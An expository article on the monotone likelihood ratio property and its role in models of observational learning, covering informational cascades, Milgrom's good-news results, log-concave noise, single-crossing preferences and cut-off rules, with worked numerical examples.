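# The monotone likelihood ratio property and learning from the actions of others

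## What is hard about learning from what other people do?

Observational learning means drawing conclusions from what other people do without knowing their reasons. For example, a newcomer might pick the busier of two restaurants, or a farmer might plant the same seed as the neighbours. Economists have modelled it since the early 1990s as a problem in decision and game theory, and their results depend on what kind of private evidence people have. A standard assumption about that evidence is the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP), under which a higher signal is always at least as good evidence for a higher state of the world.

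### The sequential model

The usual model goes back to two independent papers from 1992, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The best action depends on an unknown fact, called the state, such as the quality of a product or which of two restaurants has the better kitchen. The state, written w, is fixed before anyone acts, and everyone starts with the same probabilities over its possible values, called the prior.

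People, called agents, then act one at a time in a fixed order, once each. Before acting, an agent receives a private signal s, a piece of evidence whose distribution f(s|w) depends on the state. The agent also sees all earlier actions, but not the signals behind them. Given the state, the signals are independent, so one agent's misleading signal doesn't change the probability that the next agent's signal is misleading.

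All agents have the same preferences, and each agent's payoff depends only on their own action and the state, so nobody gains by conforming or by misleading or instructing those who act later. Agents are also fully rational and know this about one another. If they still copy each other into a mistake, the cause must come from the information they have.

Bayes' rule, which governs how probabilities change with evidence, is easiest to use in the form of odds. The odds of state w' against state w are the probability of w' divided by the probability of w. After a signal s,

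P(w'|s) / P(w|s) = [P(w') / P(w)] × [f(s|w') / f(s|w)].

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the signal is in one state as in the other. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Because signals are independent given the state, the ratios of several signals multiply.

An observer updates on an action in the same way, multiplying the odds by the probability of that action in w' divided by its probability in w. The observer works out both probabilities from how a rational agent would have chosen at that point in the line. The public belief consists of the probabilities an observer reaches from the earlier actions alone. Each agent in turn combines the public belief with one private signal and acts.

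### Two equal actions in a row

Suppose the state is high or low with equal probability. An agent chooses a high or low action and earns 1 if it matches the state and 0 otherwise. The agent's private signal is also high or low, and it matches the state with probability 2/3. A high signal is therefore twice as probable in the high state as in the low state, so it doubles the odds that the state is high, and a low signal halves them. An agent whose odds are even follows their private signal.

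| Earlier actions | Public odds, high : low | Odds after a high signal | Odds after a low signal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | follows the signal |
| high | 2 : 1 | 4 : 1 | 1 : 1 | follows the signal |
| high, low | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | follows the signal |
| high, high | 4 : 1 | 8 : 1 | 2 : 1 | high, whatever the signal |
| high, high, high | 4 : 1 | 8 : 1 | 2 : 1 | high, whatever the signal |

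Agent 1 has only a signal and follows it, so everyone can infer that signal from the action. If agent 1 chose high, agent 2 starts from odds of 2:1 in favor of high. A high signal raises the odds to 4:1, and agent 2 chooses high. A low signal brings them back to even, and agent 2 follows the signal and chooses low. Agent 2's action therefore reveals agent 2's signal too.

Now suppose the first two agents both chose high. Agent 3 starts from odds of 4:1, and even a low signal cuts them to 2:1, so agent 3 chooses high whatever its signal. Agent 4 knows this, so it learns nothing from agent 3's choice. The public odds stay at 4:1, and agent 4 and everyone after it are in the same position as agent 3. Likewise, if the first two agents choose low, everyone after them chooses low.

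The crowd settles on the wrong action with probability 1/5. When the state is high, agents 1 and 2 both choose high with probability 4/9, both choose low with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. After a split, the odds return to even, and agents 3 and 4 face the same situation agents 1 and 2 did. This repeats until a pair agrees. Each pair is four times as likely to agree on the right action as on the wrong one, so the crowd settles on the right action with probability 4/5. On average, 3.6 people have acted by the time a pair agrees, and the chance that ten people act without any pair agreeing is below 2 percent.

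The rule for ties affects these numbers. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, work out the general case, in which signals are right with probability q and an indifferent agent follows the signal with probability β. The crowd's eventual chance of being right is

q(1 − β(1 − q)) / (1 − 2βq(1 − q)).

With q = 2/3 and β = 1, this probability is 4/5. In the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, indifferent agents toss a coin, so β = 1/2. This lowers the probability to 5/7, because a second high action might now come from someone with a low signal. If indifferent agents always copied their predecessor, everyone would follow agent 1, and the crowd would be right with probability 2/3, the same as for a person alone. One reason to prefer β = 1, which Goeree and colleagues point out, is that a standard refinement of equilibrium selects it. The refinement requires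 strategies to remain optimal when other players occasionally make mistakes.

### Herds, cascades and where beliefs come to rest

Bikhchandani and colleagues called agent 3's situation an informational cascade, meaning that the agent's action no longer depends on the private signal, so observers learn nothing from it. A herd has begun when everyone takes the same action from some point on, and it is a wrong herd if that action is not best in the true state. In the example, the cascade and the herd begin together. In the more general framework of *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000), a herd can form without a cascade, because each agent would still break the herd after a strong enough signal.

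A public belief is stationary if the same action is optimal whatever signal arrives. Odds of 4:1 are stationary here. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, proves that in the sequential model, with any finite or countable number of states, the public belief always converges to a stationary one. The proof starts from the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the expected next public belief equals the current one. For example, after a single high action, the public probability of the high state is 2/3. The next action is high with probability 5/9, which raises the public probability to 4/5, and low with probability 4/9, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is 5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a bounded martingale must converge. The public belief cannot settle where actions would keep moving it, so its limit must be stationary.

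Agents' beliefs can settle far from the truth. Chen tests for adequate learning, as does *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Learning is adequate if agents' expected payoff rises to what they would get if they knew the state. Agents don't need to tell states apart if the same action is best in all of them. In the example, an agent who knew the state would get a payoff of 1. Agents 1 and 2 expect 2/3, and agent 3 expects 20/27, or about 0.74. Learning is inadequate because the expected payoff of later agents climbs towards 0.8 but never reaches it.

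### Where the evidence went

Each of these agents reasons soundly. When agent 3 has a low signal after seeing two high actions, choosing high is correct with probability two thirds. But agent 3 would also choose high with a high signal, so later agents can't learn about the low signal from that choice.

In a group of a hundred people in the low state, the first two both receive high signals with probability 1/9. If they do, the other 98 all choose high, although about 65 of them will typically have low signals. The hundred signals together would include about 30 more lows than highs. Each surplus low signal doubles the odds on the low state, so the pooled signals would favour it by about a billion to one. The public belief still favours the high state by 4:1. Wolitzky (2022), in *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*, a lecture for MIT students, describes the signal of someone who joins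 the herd as "lost to society". That person takes the signal into account but finds it outweighed, so the action reveals nothing about it. A longer herd doesn't make anyone surer, because agent 100 learns exactly as much from 99 high actions as agent 3 learns from two.

If agents could also see earlier signals, they would behave as in the table until the first cascade, but after that a long enough run of contrary signals would reverse their choices. To measure what is lost when agents see only actions, the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calculates the share of the possible improvement over acting alone that a crowd achieves. With the coin-toss rule, this share is always less than half, however precise the signals. At a precision of 2/3 it is one seventh, because the probability of choosing correctly rises from 14/21 to 15/21,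 while certainty would be 21/21.

The herd rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. If one low signal of ordinary quality were announced to everybody, the public odds would fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the next agent with a low signal would choose low. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasized this fragility in 1992 because they wanted to explain fads and sudden reversals as well as conformity. Older explanations of conformity, such as sanctions on deviants or a taste for fitting in, predict instead that a custom becomes more stable as more people adopt it.

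Banerjee emphasized the harm that each follower does to later people, which he called the "herd externality". In his example, a hundred diners choose between two neighbouring restaurants, with a prior of 51 to 49 in favour of restaurant A. Ninety-nine diners have a signal for B, but the one with a signal for A chooses first. The second diner's signal for B cancels the first diner's signal for A, which leaves the prior of 51 to 49, so the second diner goes to A, and then so does everyone else. If the second diner had followed their own signal, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant, added their own signal for B, and gone there, and everyone else would have followed.

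The formal model in his paper is harsher than the restaurant example. People look for the one option in a continuum that has a payoff. Each person receives a signal with some probability, and the signal either identifies that option exactly or carries no information. If half the people get a signal and half the signals are right, his formula gives a one in three chance that nobody ever picks the right option, however large the population. In those cases, some people receive a correct signal but follow the crowd to another option. He also showed that a large enough population does better on average if the first few people cannot see one another's choices, because their actions then reveal their own signals to later choosers. In the hundred-person example, if the first hundred chose without seeing one another's choices, the majority among them would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.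 But the early choosers would lose the chance to learn from one another, and the rule would probably be hard to enforce at a restaurant.

Acting in sequence does not by itself prevent learning. Banerjee gives an example in which each agent observes a normally distributed signal about an unknown average and announces a best guess of it, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Any change in the signal changes the guess, so later agents can infer the signal from the guess, and the guesses converge on the truth. When there are only two actions, a person's choice reveals at most which side of a line their evidence fell on. Once the public belief is strong enough, all the evidence that anyone could receive falls on the same side.

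An observer can learn from an action only if the action is more probable in some states than in others. With two states and two signals, it is easy to see when that holds and which state the action is evidence for. With many signals it is harder. The signals that lead someone to choose the high action might include some typical of high states and some typical of low ones, and the action might then be poor evidence of the state. Bikhchandani and colleagues excluded this in their general model by assuming the MLRP, so that later agents could infer from every informative adoption that the adopter's signal was above some threshold. What does that assumption guarantee about the link between actions and states, and is it enough to bring the crowd to the right action?

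## What does the property say about a family of signals?

The MLRP is a condition on how the probabilities of signals change with the state. It concerns a whole family of distributions, one for each state, and it makes sense only when both the states and the signals run from low to high. Take any two states, with w' higher than w. The family has the property if the likelihood ratio

f(s|w') / f(s|w)

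never falls as s rises, whichever pair of states one picks. If the ratio always rises, the family has the strict version. The two-signal example of the previous section qualifies, because the ratio there is 1/2 for a low signal and 2 for a high one. Under the MLRP, a higher signal always leaves the odds on the higher state at least as large as a lower signal would.

### The property as a determinant

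Take two signals, with s' higher than s. Multiplying out their ratios gives an equivalent inequality:

f(s'|w') f(s|w) ≥ f(s'|w) f(s|w').

The product form still works when some signals cannot occur in some states. Suppose that in state w the signal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and w. A signal between w and a higher state w' is then impossible in state w, so the ratio has a zero denominator, but the products are well defined and the inequality holds. Zou (2025) uses the products for this reason in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*.

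The four probabilities form a 2-by-2 table, with the lower state in the top row and the lower signal in the left column. In the two-signal example, the rows are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The left side of the inequality minus the right side is the determinant of this table, here 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3. The MLRP holds when every such determinant is zero or positive, a condition that statisticians call total positivity of order 2. Order 3 also requires this of every 3-by-3 determinant, and higher orders extend the requirement to larger tables. The MLRP does not imply these higher orders. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) includes a family that satisfies order 2 strictly but fails order 3.

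Bayes' rule preserves the property because it does not change the sign of the determinant. It turns a table of signal probabilities into a table of posterior probabilities by multiplying each row by the prior probability of its state and dividing each column by the overall probability of its signal. Each step multiplies the determinant by a positive number. Posterior beliefs therefore have the MLRP whenever the signals do, as Liang (2022) points out in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. This means that a higher signal makes higher states relatively more probable.

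### What statisticians wanted it for

Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, developed the property to find out which decision rules a statistician needs to consider. Their main case was the one-sided test of whether an unknown quantity lies above some level. Earlier work had found, for particular families of distributions, that good procedures have a single threshold, with one decision below it and the other above. Karlin and Rubin extended this to the many kinds of decision problem in which the likelihood ratio is monotone, including problems with more than two actions. In these problems, monotone rules (those that never choose a lower action after a higher observation) are "essentially complete", meaning that for any other rule, some monotone rule does at least as well in every state.

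A factory inspection shows why this was useful. Lehmann (1959), in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, considers a lot of N items, of which an unknown number D are defective. An inspector draws n items and finds x defective ones. The ratio between the probability of x when there are D + 1 defectives and its probability when there are D is

[(D + 1) / (N − D)] × [(N − D − n + x) / (D + 1 − x)],

which rises with x. For a lot of 100, a sample of 10, and a comparison of six defectives with five, the ratio is 0.89 if the inspector finds none, 1.09 after one, and 1.37 after two. The inspector should therefore reject the lot when x is too large. The threshold depends only on how often the inspector is willing to reject a lot that is just acceptable. The same test is then the most powerful one against every worse lot, so the inspector needn't guess how bad a bad lot would be.

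### Checking families by hand

For normal signals with mean w and variance σ², the squared terms in s cancel, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

[(w' − w) / σ²] × [s − (w + w') / 2].

If signals are normally distributed with the same variance in both states and a higher mean in the higher state, the log likelihood ratio is a straight line in the signal s with a positive slope, so the family has the strict MLRP. A signal halfway between the two means leaves the odds unchanged. With means 0 and 1 and a variance of 1, a signal of 2 multiplies the odds on the higher state by about 4.5, and a signal of 5 multiplies them by about 90.

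The check is as short for several other common families.

| Signal | Meaning of the state w | Likelihood ratio of w' to w | Effect of one more unit of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson count | mean count | (w'/w)^s × exp(w − w') | multiplies the ratio by w'/w |
| Binomial, successes in n trials | chance of success per trial | (w'/w)^s × [(1 − w')/(1 − w)]^(n − s) | multiplies the ratio by w'(1 − w) / [w(1 − w')] |
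| Exponential waiting time | mean wait | (w/w') × exp[s(1/w − 1/w')] | multiplies the ratio by exp(1/w − 1/w') |

In each row, one more unit of signal multiplies the ratio by a constant greater than 1. All three families, like the normal, are what Lehmann calls one-parameter exponential families, with densities of the form C(w) h(s) exp[Q(w)T(s)]. The factor h(s) cancels from the ratio, which rises with T(s) whenever Q rises with w. The direction depends on how one labels the state. If w were the rate at which events arrive instead of the mean wait, longer waits would be evidence for lower states.

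The Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has much heavier tails, fails the test when the state is its centre. Lecture notes by Mackey, Zhang and Wang (2015), *STATS 300A Lecture 13*, give the reason. The likelihood ratio of a centre at w > 0 to a centre at 0 is

(1 + s²) / [1 + (s − w)²].

This ratio tends to 1 as s goes to infinity in either direction, but at s = 0 it is 1/(1 + w²), which is less than 1, so it can't be monotone. With w = 1, the ratio is 2.5 at a signal of 2, 1.23 at 10, and 1.02 at 100. Extreme errors are so common under a Cauchy distribution that a reading of 100 is almost certainly an error whichever centre is the true one, so it is weaker evidence for the higher centre than a reading of 2.

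Normal signals can fail too, if the state changes their variance as well as their mean. Dümbgen and Mösching (2022), in *On Stochastic Orders and Total Positivity*, compare a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 to one with mean 3 and variance 6. The ratio of the second density to the first is smallest at a signal of 0.6 and grows without limit on either side of it. A signal of −3 is about 60 times as probable under the distribution with mean 3, because it lies four standard deviations below the other mean. Two gamma distributions with these means and variances do satisfy the condition, so means and variances alone don't determine whether it holds.

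The shape of a single distribution does not determine whether a family has the property. The Cauchy family lacks it when the state is the centre of the distribution, but Lehmann shows that the family has it when the state is the spread and the signal is the absolute value of the observation. Large readings are then reliable evidence of a large spread.

### Signals equal to the state plus noise

Many models use location-shift signals, which equal the state plus noise whose distribution is the same in every state. If the noise has density g, then f(s|w) = g(s − w). Such a family has the MLRP exactly when g is log-concave, meaning that log g is concave. Lehmann and Zou both prove this.

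Suppose first that log g is concave. For w' > w and s' > s, the MLRP involves g at four points. The lowest is s − w', the highest is s' − w, and the other two, s − w and s' − w', lie between them. The two inner points have the same sum as the two outer ones. A concave function has at least as large a total at two inner points as at two outer points with the same sum, so

log g(s − w) + log g(s' − w') ≥ log g(s − w') + log g(s' − w).

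Taking exponentials gives the product form of the MLRP. For the converse, we can choose the states and signals so that both inner points equal the midpoint m of the outer points a and b. The MLRP then becomes g(a)g(b) ≤ g(m)². So log g at any midpoint is at least the average of log g at the two ends, which makes log g concave if the density is continuous.

Normal, logistic, uniform and exponential noise are all log-concave. The double exponential density, ½exp(−|s − w|), is log-concave but not strictly, since its logarithm is made of two straight lines. Its likelihood ratio is flat below w, rises between w and w', and is flat again above w', so the family has the weak property but not the strict one. Cauchy and Pareto noise are not log-concave. The sum of two log-concave densities may not be log-concave either, as Zou notes, for instance when their peaks are far apart.

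When the condition fails, a stricter standard can lower the average quality of what is selected. Liang describes an example by Lagziel and Lehrer in which an editor relies on a referee who reports a paper's true grade with probability 0.8 and otherwise errs by exactly two steps, up or down with equal probability. A report of A+ therefore rules out a true grade of A, which is one step away, but not A−. If the editor publishes only the top-rated 5 percent of papers, their average quality is close to B+, because many of them are weaker papers that the referee overrated. If the editor publishes the top-rated 13 percent, the average rises to A−.

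Similar reversals can occur without the odd gap in the referee's errors. A theorem by Chambers and Healy, which Liang also reports, covers noise that is symmetric, single-peaked, bounded and zero on average. For any bounded unknown quantity, one can construct such noise so that some higher signal is worse news than some lower one.

### Better news for every prior

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives an example in which a higher number is worse news. A firm's profit equals an employee's effort, which is between 0 and 0.9, plus luck, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A profit of 1.0 can come only from zero effort and good luck, while a profit of 0.1 can come only from an effort of 0.1 and bad luck. The employer should therefore infer less effort from the higher profit.

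Milgrom defines a more favourable signal using first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution over states strictly dominates another if it gives no more probability to states at or below w*, for every w*, and strictly less for at least one w*. Equivalently, everyone whose payoff rises with the state prefers it. Signal s' is more favourable than signal s if, for every prior that leaves some uncertainty, the posterior after s' strictly dominates the posterior after s.

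Proposition 1 in Milgrom's paper reduces this to a comparison of likelihood ratios. Signal s' is more favourable than s if and only if, for every pair of states w' > w,

f(s'|w') f(s|w) > f(s'|w) f(s|w').

The inequality is necessary because the definition covers every prior, including one that gives probability 1/2 to each of w and w'. Under that prior, the posterior odds on w' equal the likelihood ratio of the signal. With only two possible states, the dominating posterior is the one that gives w' more probability, so s' must have the larger ratio. The same argument works for every pair of states.

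To see that the inequality is sufficient, take any prior P and any state w* such that the true state may lie on either side of the line, at or below w* or above it. The inequality holds for each pair made of a state w at or below w* and a state w' above it. Multiply it by P(w)P(w') and add up over all such pairs. Each side factors into a product of two sums:

[Σ P(w')f(s'|w')] × [Σ P(w)f(s|w)] > [Σ P(w)f(s'|w)] × [Σ P(w')f(s|w')],

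where the sums over w' run over states above w* and the sums over w run over the rest. Dividing through shows that the posterior odds that the state lies above w* are higher after s' than after s. The posterior probability of "w* or below" is therefore lower after s'. This holds at every such w*, so the posterior after s' dominates. With a continuum of states, integrals replace the sums.

Proposition 2 applies this result to all the signals at once. A family has the strict MLRP if and only if every higher signal is more favourable than every lower one. Liang gives the matching result for the weak property, with weak dominance in place of strict.

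The words "for every prior" matter a great deal in observational learning, because the public belief keeps changing. Suppose there are three states, and that a signal called "up" has probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 in the low, middle and high states. The only other signal is "down". If the three states are equally likely beforehand, up is better news than down:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
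| Posterior after up | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Posterior after down | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Now suppose that earlier actions have nearly ruled out the low state and left the other two equally likely. An up signal lowers the probability of the high state to 0.46 and a down signal raises it to 0.57, so the ranking of the two signals has reversed. Under the MLRP this reversal can't happen, so agents rank the signals the same way wherever they are in the line.

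Milgrom's framework also defines good and bad news in absolute terms. A signal is neutral if it is equally probable in every state, since it then leaves every prior unchanged. A signal is good news if its probability rises with the state and bad news if it falls. For example, a month without a breakdown is good news about a machine's reliability.

### Stochastic dominance is not enough

A weaker way to link signals to states is to require only that the signal distribution in a higher state dominates the distribution in a lower one. High signals are then more common in high states. The MLRP implies this, as Dümbgen and Mösching show by adding up the product inequality over all signals s' above some level t and all signals s at or below it. The result is

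P(signal above t | w') × P(signal at most t | w) ≥ P(signal above t | w) × P(signal at most t | w'),

which simplifies to the statement that a signal above t is at least as probable in w' as in w.

The converse fails, and three signals are enough to show it.

| Signal | Probability in low state | Probability in high state | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high state, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
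| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.50 |

A signal above 1 has probability 0.6 in the low state and 0.7 in the high state, and a signal above 2 has probability 0.4 in both, so the high-state distribution dominates. But the likelihood ratio of the high state to the low state is 0.75 at signal 1, 1.5 at signal 2 and 1 at signal 3. Signal 2 is therefore the strongest evidence for the high state, and signal 3 is neutral. An agent whose prior leans slightly towards the low state would choose the high action after signal 2 and the low action after signal 1 or 3.

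Dümbgen and Mösching show that two distributions satisfy the likelihood ratio condition if and only if dominance still holds within every interval of signals that can occur in both states. Dominance alone does not guarantee this. In the table, if someone learns only that the signal was 2 or 3, the probability that it was 3 is 2/3 in the low state and 4/7 in the high state, so the order is reversed. Intervals matter in observational learning because an action usually reveals only a range of signals. Milgrom's Proposition 4 covers information of this kind for signals with the strict MLRP.

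### When signals can be relabelled

The family in the last table lacks the MLRP partly because of how its signals are labeled. Swapping the labels of signals 2 and 3 puts the ratios in the order 0.75, 1, 1.5, and the family then has the MLRP. The swap does not change agents' information or choices, because they care only about what a signal implies for the state.

Signals needn't be numbers, and Milgrom mentions geological reports and satellite photographs as examples. Two signals are equivalent if they have the same likelihood ratio for every pair of states, and comparable if they are equivalent or one is more favourable than the other. By Milgrom's Proposition 3, if every two signals are comparable, one can relabel each signal s as a number H(s) without losing information about the state, and the resulting family has the strict MLRP.

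For any prior that leaves some uncertainty and any bounded, increasing function of the state, let H(s) be the expected value of that function after signal s. A more favourable signal gives a dominating posterior and so a larger H, while equivalent signals give the same H. H therefore ranks the signals by favourability, and the result follows from Proposition 2.

With two states, signals can always be ordered by their likelihood ratios, because each signal has only one. If each signal is relabelled with its ratio, the MLRP holds by construction. The signals with a ratio of 2, for instance, are each twice as probable in the high state, so the label "2" is also twice as probable there. Even Cauchy signals have the MLRP after relabelling, although their order is no longer that of the measurements. With centres at 0 and 1, a reading of 100 falls between readings of 0.5 and 1 in the new order.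 Assuming the MLRP in a two-state model therefore does not restrict the evidence that agents can receive.

With three states, it may be impossible to order the signals so that the property holds. Suppose a patient's dose of a drug may be too low, right or too high, and the patient feels unwell with probability 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7 respectively, and otherwise feels well. Comparing "right" with "too low", the likelihood ratio is 7/3 for feeling well and 3/7 for feeling unwell, so feeling well would have to be the higher signal. Comparing "too high" with "right", the ratios are reversed, so feeling unwell would have to be the higher signal. No labelling satisfies both. The patient's report helps show whether the dose is wrong, but not whether to raise or lower it.

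Listing "right" last would remove the conflict, because feeling well would then be the higher signal in every comparison. But the decision usually determines the order of the states. A doctor choosing among a smaller, an unchanged and a larger dose needs the states ordered from too high to too low, with "right" in the middle.

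## Why does the property make high actions more likely in high states?

The MLRP is a condition on signals, but people who act in sequence see only one another's actions. Agents whose preferences are also ordered choose higher actions after higher signals. High signals are more probable in high states, so high actions are too. Each action shows that the agent's signal lay in a certain range, and a higher range is stronger evidence of a high state, so the actions also have the MLRP.

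### Preferences that cross once

Suppose a shopkeeper must order 10 or 20 umbrellas before knowing how wet the season will be. The small order earns more up to some level of rain, and the large order earns more at every level above it. Preferences like these are single-crossing, meaning that the preference between any two actions flips at most once as the state rises. The higher of two actions is the one that does better in high states.

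Whether preferences are single-crossing depends only on the sign of the gain from moving to the higher action. If that gain is −1, 3 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3, the preferences are still single-crossing, although the gain falls between states 2 and 3. Many models use the stronger assumption that the gain itself rises with the state, as it does when an agent's loss is the square of the distance between action and state.

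The rest of the argument uses a three-state example. The states 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely at first, and a signal is normally distributed around the state with a standard deviation of 1. The low action is right in state 1, the middle action in state 2 and the high action in state 3. An agent earns 1 for the right action and 0 otherwise. Moving from the low to the middle action therefore changes the payoff by −1, 1 and 0 in states 1, 2 and 3. The definition used by Kartik and colleagues allows the tie in state 3. Some stricter definitions don't, but the cut-off argument below works either way.

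### Why agents follow cut-off rules

Take any two actions, and let d(w) be the payoff of the higher one minus the payoff of the lower one in state w. With single-crossing preferences there is some state w₀ such that d is never positive below it and never negative above it. An agent with public belief P and signal s prefers the higher action if the sum of P(w) f(s|w) d(w) over all states is positive. Dividing by f(s|w₀) doesn't change the sign, so the condition becomes

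Σ P(w) d(w) × [f(s|w) / f(s|w₀)] > 0.

As the signal rises, the MLRP means that the ratio in brackets never falls for states above w₀ and never rises for states below it. Since d(w) is zero or positive above w₀ and zero or negative below it, the term for each of these states never falls. The term for w₀ stays constant. The sum therefore never falls, so once it is positive it stays positive.

The agent switches from the lower to the higher of any two actions at most once as the signal rises, so a higher signal never lowers the best action. The agent therefore follows a cut-off rule, taking each action on one interval of signals.

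In the example, the sum for the middle action against the low one is P(2) − P(1) × exp(1.5 − s), which is zero at

s = 1.5 + log[P(1)/P(2)].

The matching cut-off between the middle and high actions is 2.5 + log[P(2)/P(3)]. When the states are equally likely, both logarithms are zero, and the agent chooses low below 1.5, middle between 1.5 and 2.5, and high above 2.5. An agent whose loss was the square of the distance between the action and the state would use cut-offs of 0.99 and 3.01, because the middle action is then a safe compromise when the agent is unsure. With some public beliefs, no signal makes the middle action best. For example, if states 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the agent switches straight from low to high at a signal of 2.

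Karlin and Rubin proved an earlier, related theorem on monotone rules. It uses no prior and makes a different assumption about payoffs, which Quah and Strulovici describe in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*. In each state, the payoff has a single peak as the action varies, and the peak moves up with the state. Brown, Cohen and Strawderman, in *A Complete Class Theorem*, strengthened the conclusion for the strict MLRP. Given any rule that is not monotone, they construct a monotone one that does strictly better for every loss in a class of bowl-shaped losses, so a statistician can improve the rule without knowing the exact loss. Agents in a line do have a prior, the public belief, and the proof above works for any public belief. Every agent therefore follows a cut-off rule, though the cut-offs move as the public belief changes.

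### High signals in high states

The MLRP implies stochastic dominance, as the previous section showed, so a signal is at least as likely to exceed any given cut-off in a higher state as in a lower one.

An agent takes a given action or a higher one exactly when the signal passes that action's cut-off, so the probability of doing so rises with the state. In the example, the first agent chooses at least the middle action with probability 0.31 in state 1, 0.69 in state 2 and 0.93 in state 3. The probabilities of the high action are 0.07, 0.31 and 0.69.

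### An action is itself a signal

An observer usually sees exactly which action an agent took, not just that it was at least the middle one. The probability of a particular action need not always rise or always fall as the state increases.

| Action of the first agent | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Likelihood ratio, 2 to 1 | Likelihood ratio, 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
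| Middle | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| High | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 4.62 | 2.24 |

The middle action is most common in state 2 and equally common in states 1 and 3, so it is neither good nor bad news in Milgrom's absolute sense. But each column of likelihood ratios rises from the low action to the high one, so the middle action is better news than the low action and worse than the high action, whatever the observer believed before.

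This ordering comes from the intervals of signals that lead to each action. An observer who knows the public belief can work out the agent's cut-offs, and so learns from the action which interval the signal fell in. By Proposition 4 in Milgrom's paper, if signals have the strict MLRP, learning that the signal lay in the higher of two intervals is more favourable news than learning that it lay in the lower. One interval is higher than another if at least one of its ends is higher than the matching end of the other and neither is lower.

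To prove this, Milgrom takes any prior and any payoff that rises with the state. The expected payoff after learning only that the signal lies in an interval is a weighted average of the expected payoffs after each signal in that interval. Those payoffs rise with the signal, so the average lies between the values at the two ends. If two intervals don't overlap, the average for the upper one is therefore at least as high as the average for the lower one. If they overlap, as 1.5 to 3 and 1 to 2.5 do, Milgrom compares both with the common part, 1.5 to 2.5. Adding the signals from 2.5 to 3 raises the average, and adding the signals from 1 to 1.5 lowers it.

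An observer who sees only the action draws the same inference from a person who barely chose high as from one who had no doubt. The action is therefore weaker evidence than the strongest signals that lead to it and stronger evidence than the weakest. A signal of 2.5 favours state 3 over state 1 by 2.7 to 1, and a signal of 3.5 favours it by 20 to 1. The high action, which follows either signal, favours it by 10.4 to 1.

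The signal intervals that lead one agent to different actions don't overlap, but the intervals of two agents with different cut-offs can. If one agent chooses high only when their signal is above 2.5, that choice is 10.4 times as likely in state 3 as in state 1. If another agent's cut-off is 1.5, the same choice is only 3.0 times as likely.

The weak MLRP is enough for actions to inherit the weak MLRP. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, proves this for finite sets of states, signals and actions by adding up the product form of the property. Take a higher action a' and a lower action a. Every signal s' that leads to a' is above every signal s that leads to a, so for w' > w,

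f(s'|w') f(s|w) ≥ f(s'|w) f(s|w').

Summing over all such pairs of signals gives

P(a'|w') P(a|w) ≥ P(a'|w) P(a|w'),

which is the MLRP for actions. Bhatt extends the proof to agents who randomize when two actions tie. If an agent sometimes takes a and sometimes a' after the same signal, that signal adds the same amount to both sides and cancels.

Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Quickest Detection with Social Learning*, reaches the result by multiplying two tables to get the probability of each action in each state. The first table gives the probability of each signal in each state. The second has a row for each signal and a column for each action, with a 1 where the agent takes that action after that signal and a 0 elsewhere. Under a cut-off rule, the 1s move to the right down the rows, so no 2-by-2 determinant in the second table is negative. The MLRP ensures that none in the first table is negative.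 Every 2-by-2 determinant of the product is a sum of products of determinants from the two tables, so it can't be negative either.

Bikhchandani and colleagues write the observer's update in logarithms, so that each action adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the public log odds of one state against another. In the example, a low, middle or high first action changes the log odds of state 2 against state 1 by −0.81, 0.46 or 1.53. Earlier actions affect the size of the change only through the current public belief, because that belief determines the cut-offs.

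### When one condition fails

Athey's *Monotone Comparative Statics under Uncertainty* (2002) contains the general theorem behind the cut-off argument and a converse that Bhatt reports. The best action rises with the signal for every single-crossing preference only if the signals have the MLRP. It rises for every family of signals with the MLRP only if the preferences are single-crossing, so weakening either condition requires strengthening the other.

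The MLRP is needed to prevent reversals like the one in the previous section's three-signal example, where an agent chose the high action after signal 2 but not after signal 3. Whenever the property fails for some pair of states, the same kind of reversal can happen to an agent who has ruled out all other states.

Chen describes speculative investors deciding whether to buy an asset that is undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued (states 1, 2 and 3). Compared with not buying, buying earns 1 in state 1, because the price will recover, and 1 in state 3, because the investor hopes to profit from a bubble. It loses 1 in state 2. As the state rises, the investor therefore goes from preferring to buy to preferring not to, and then back again.

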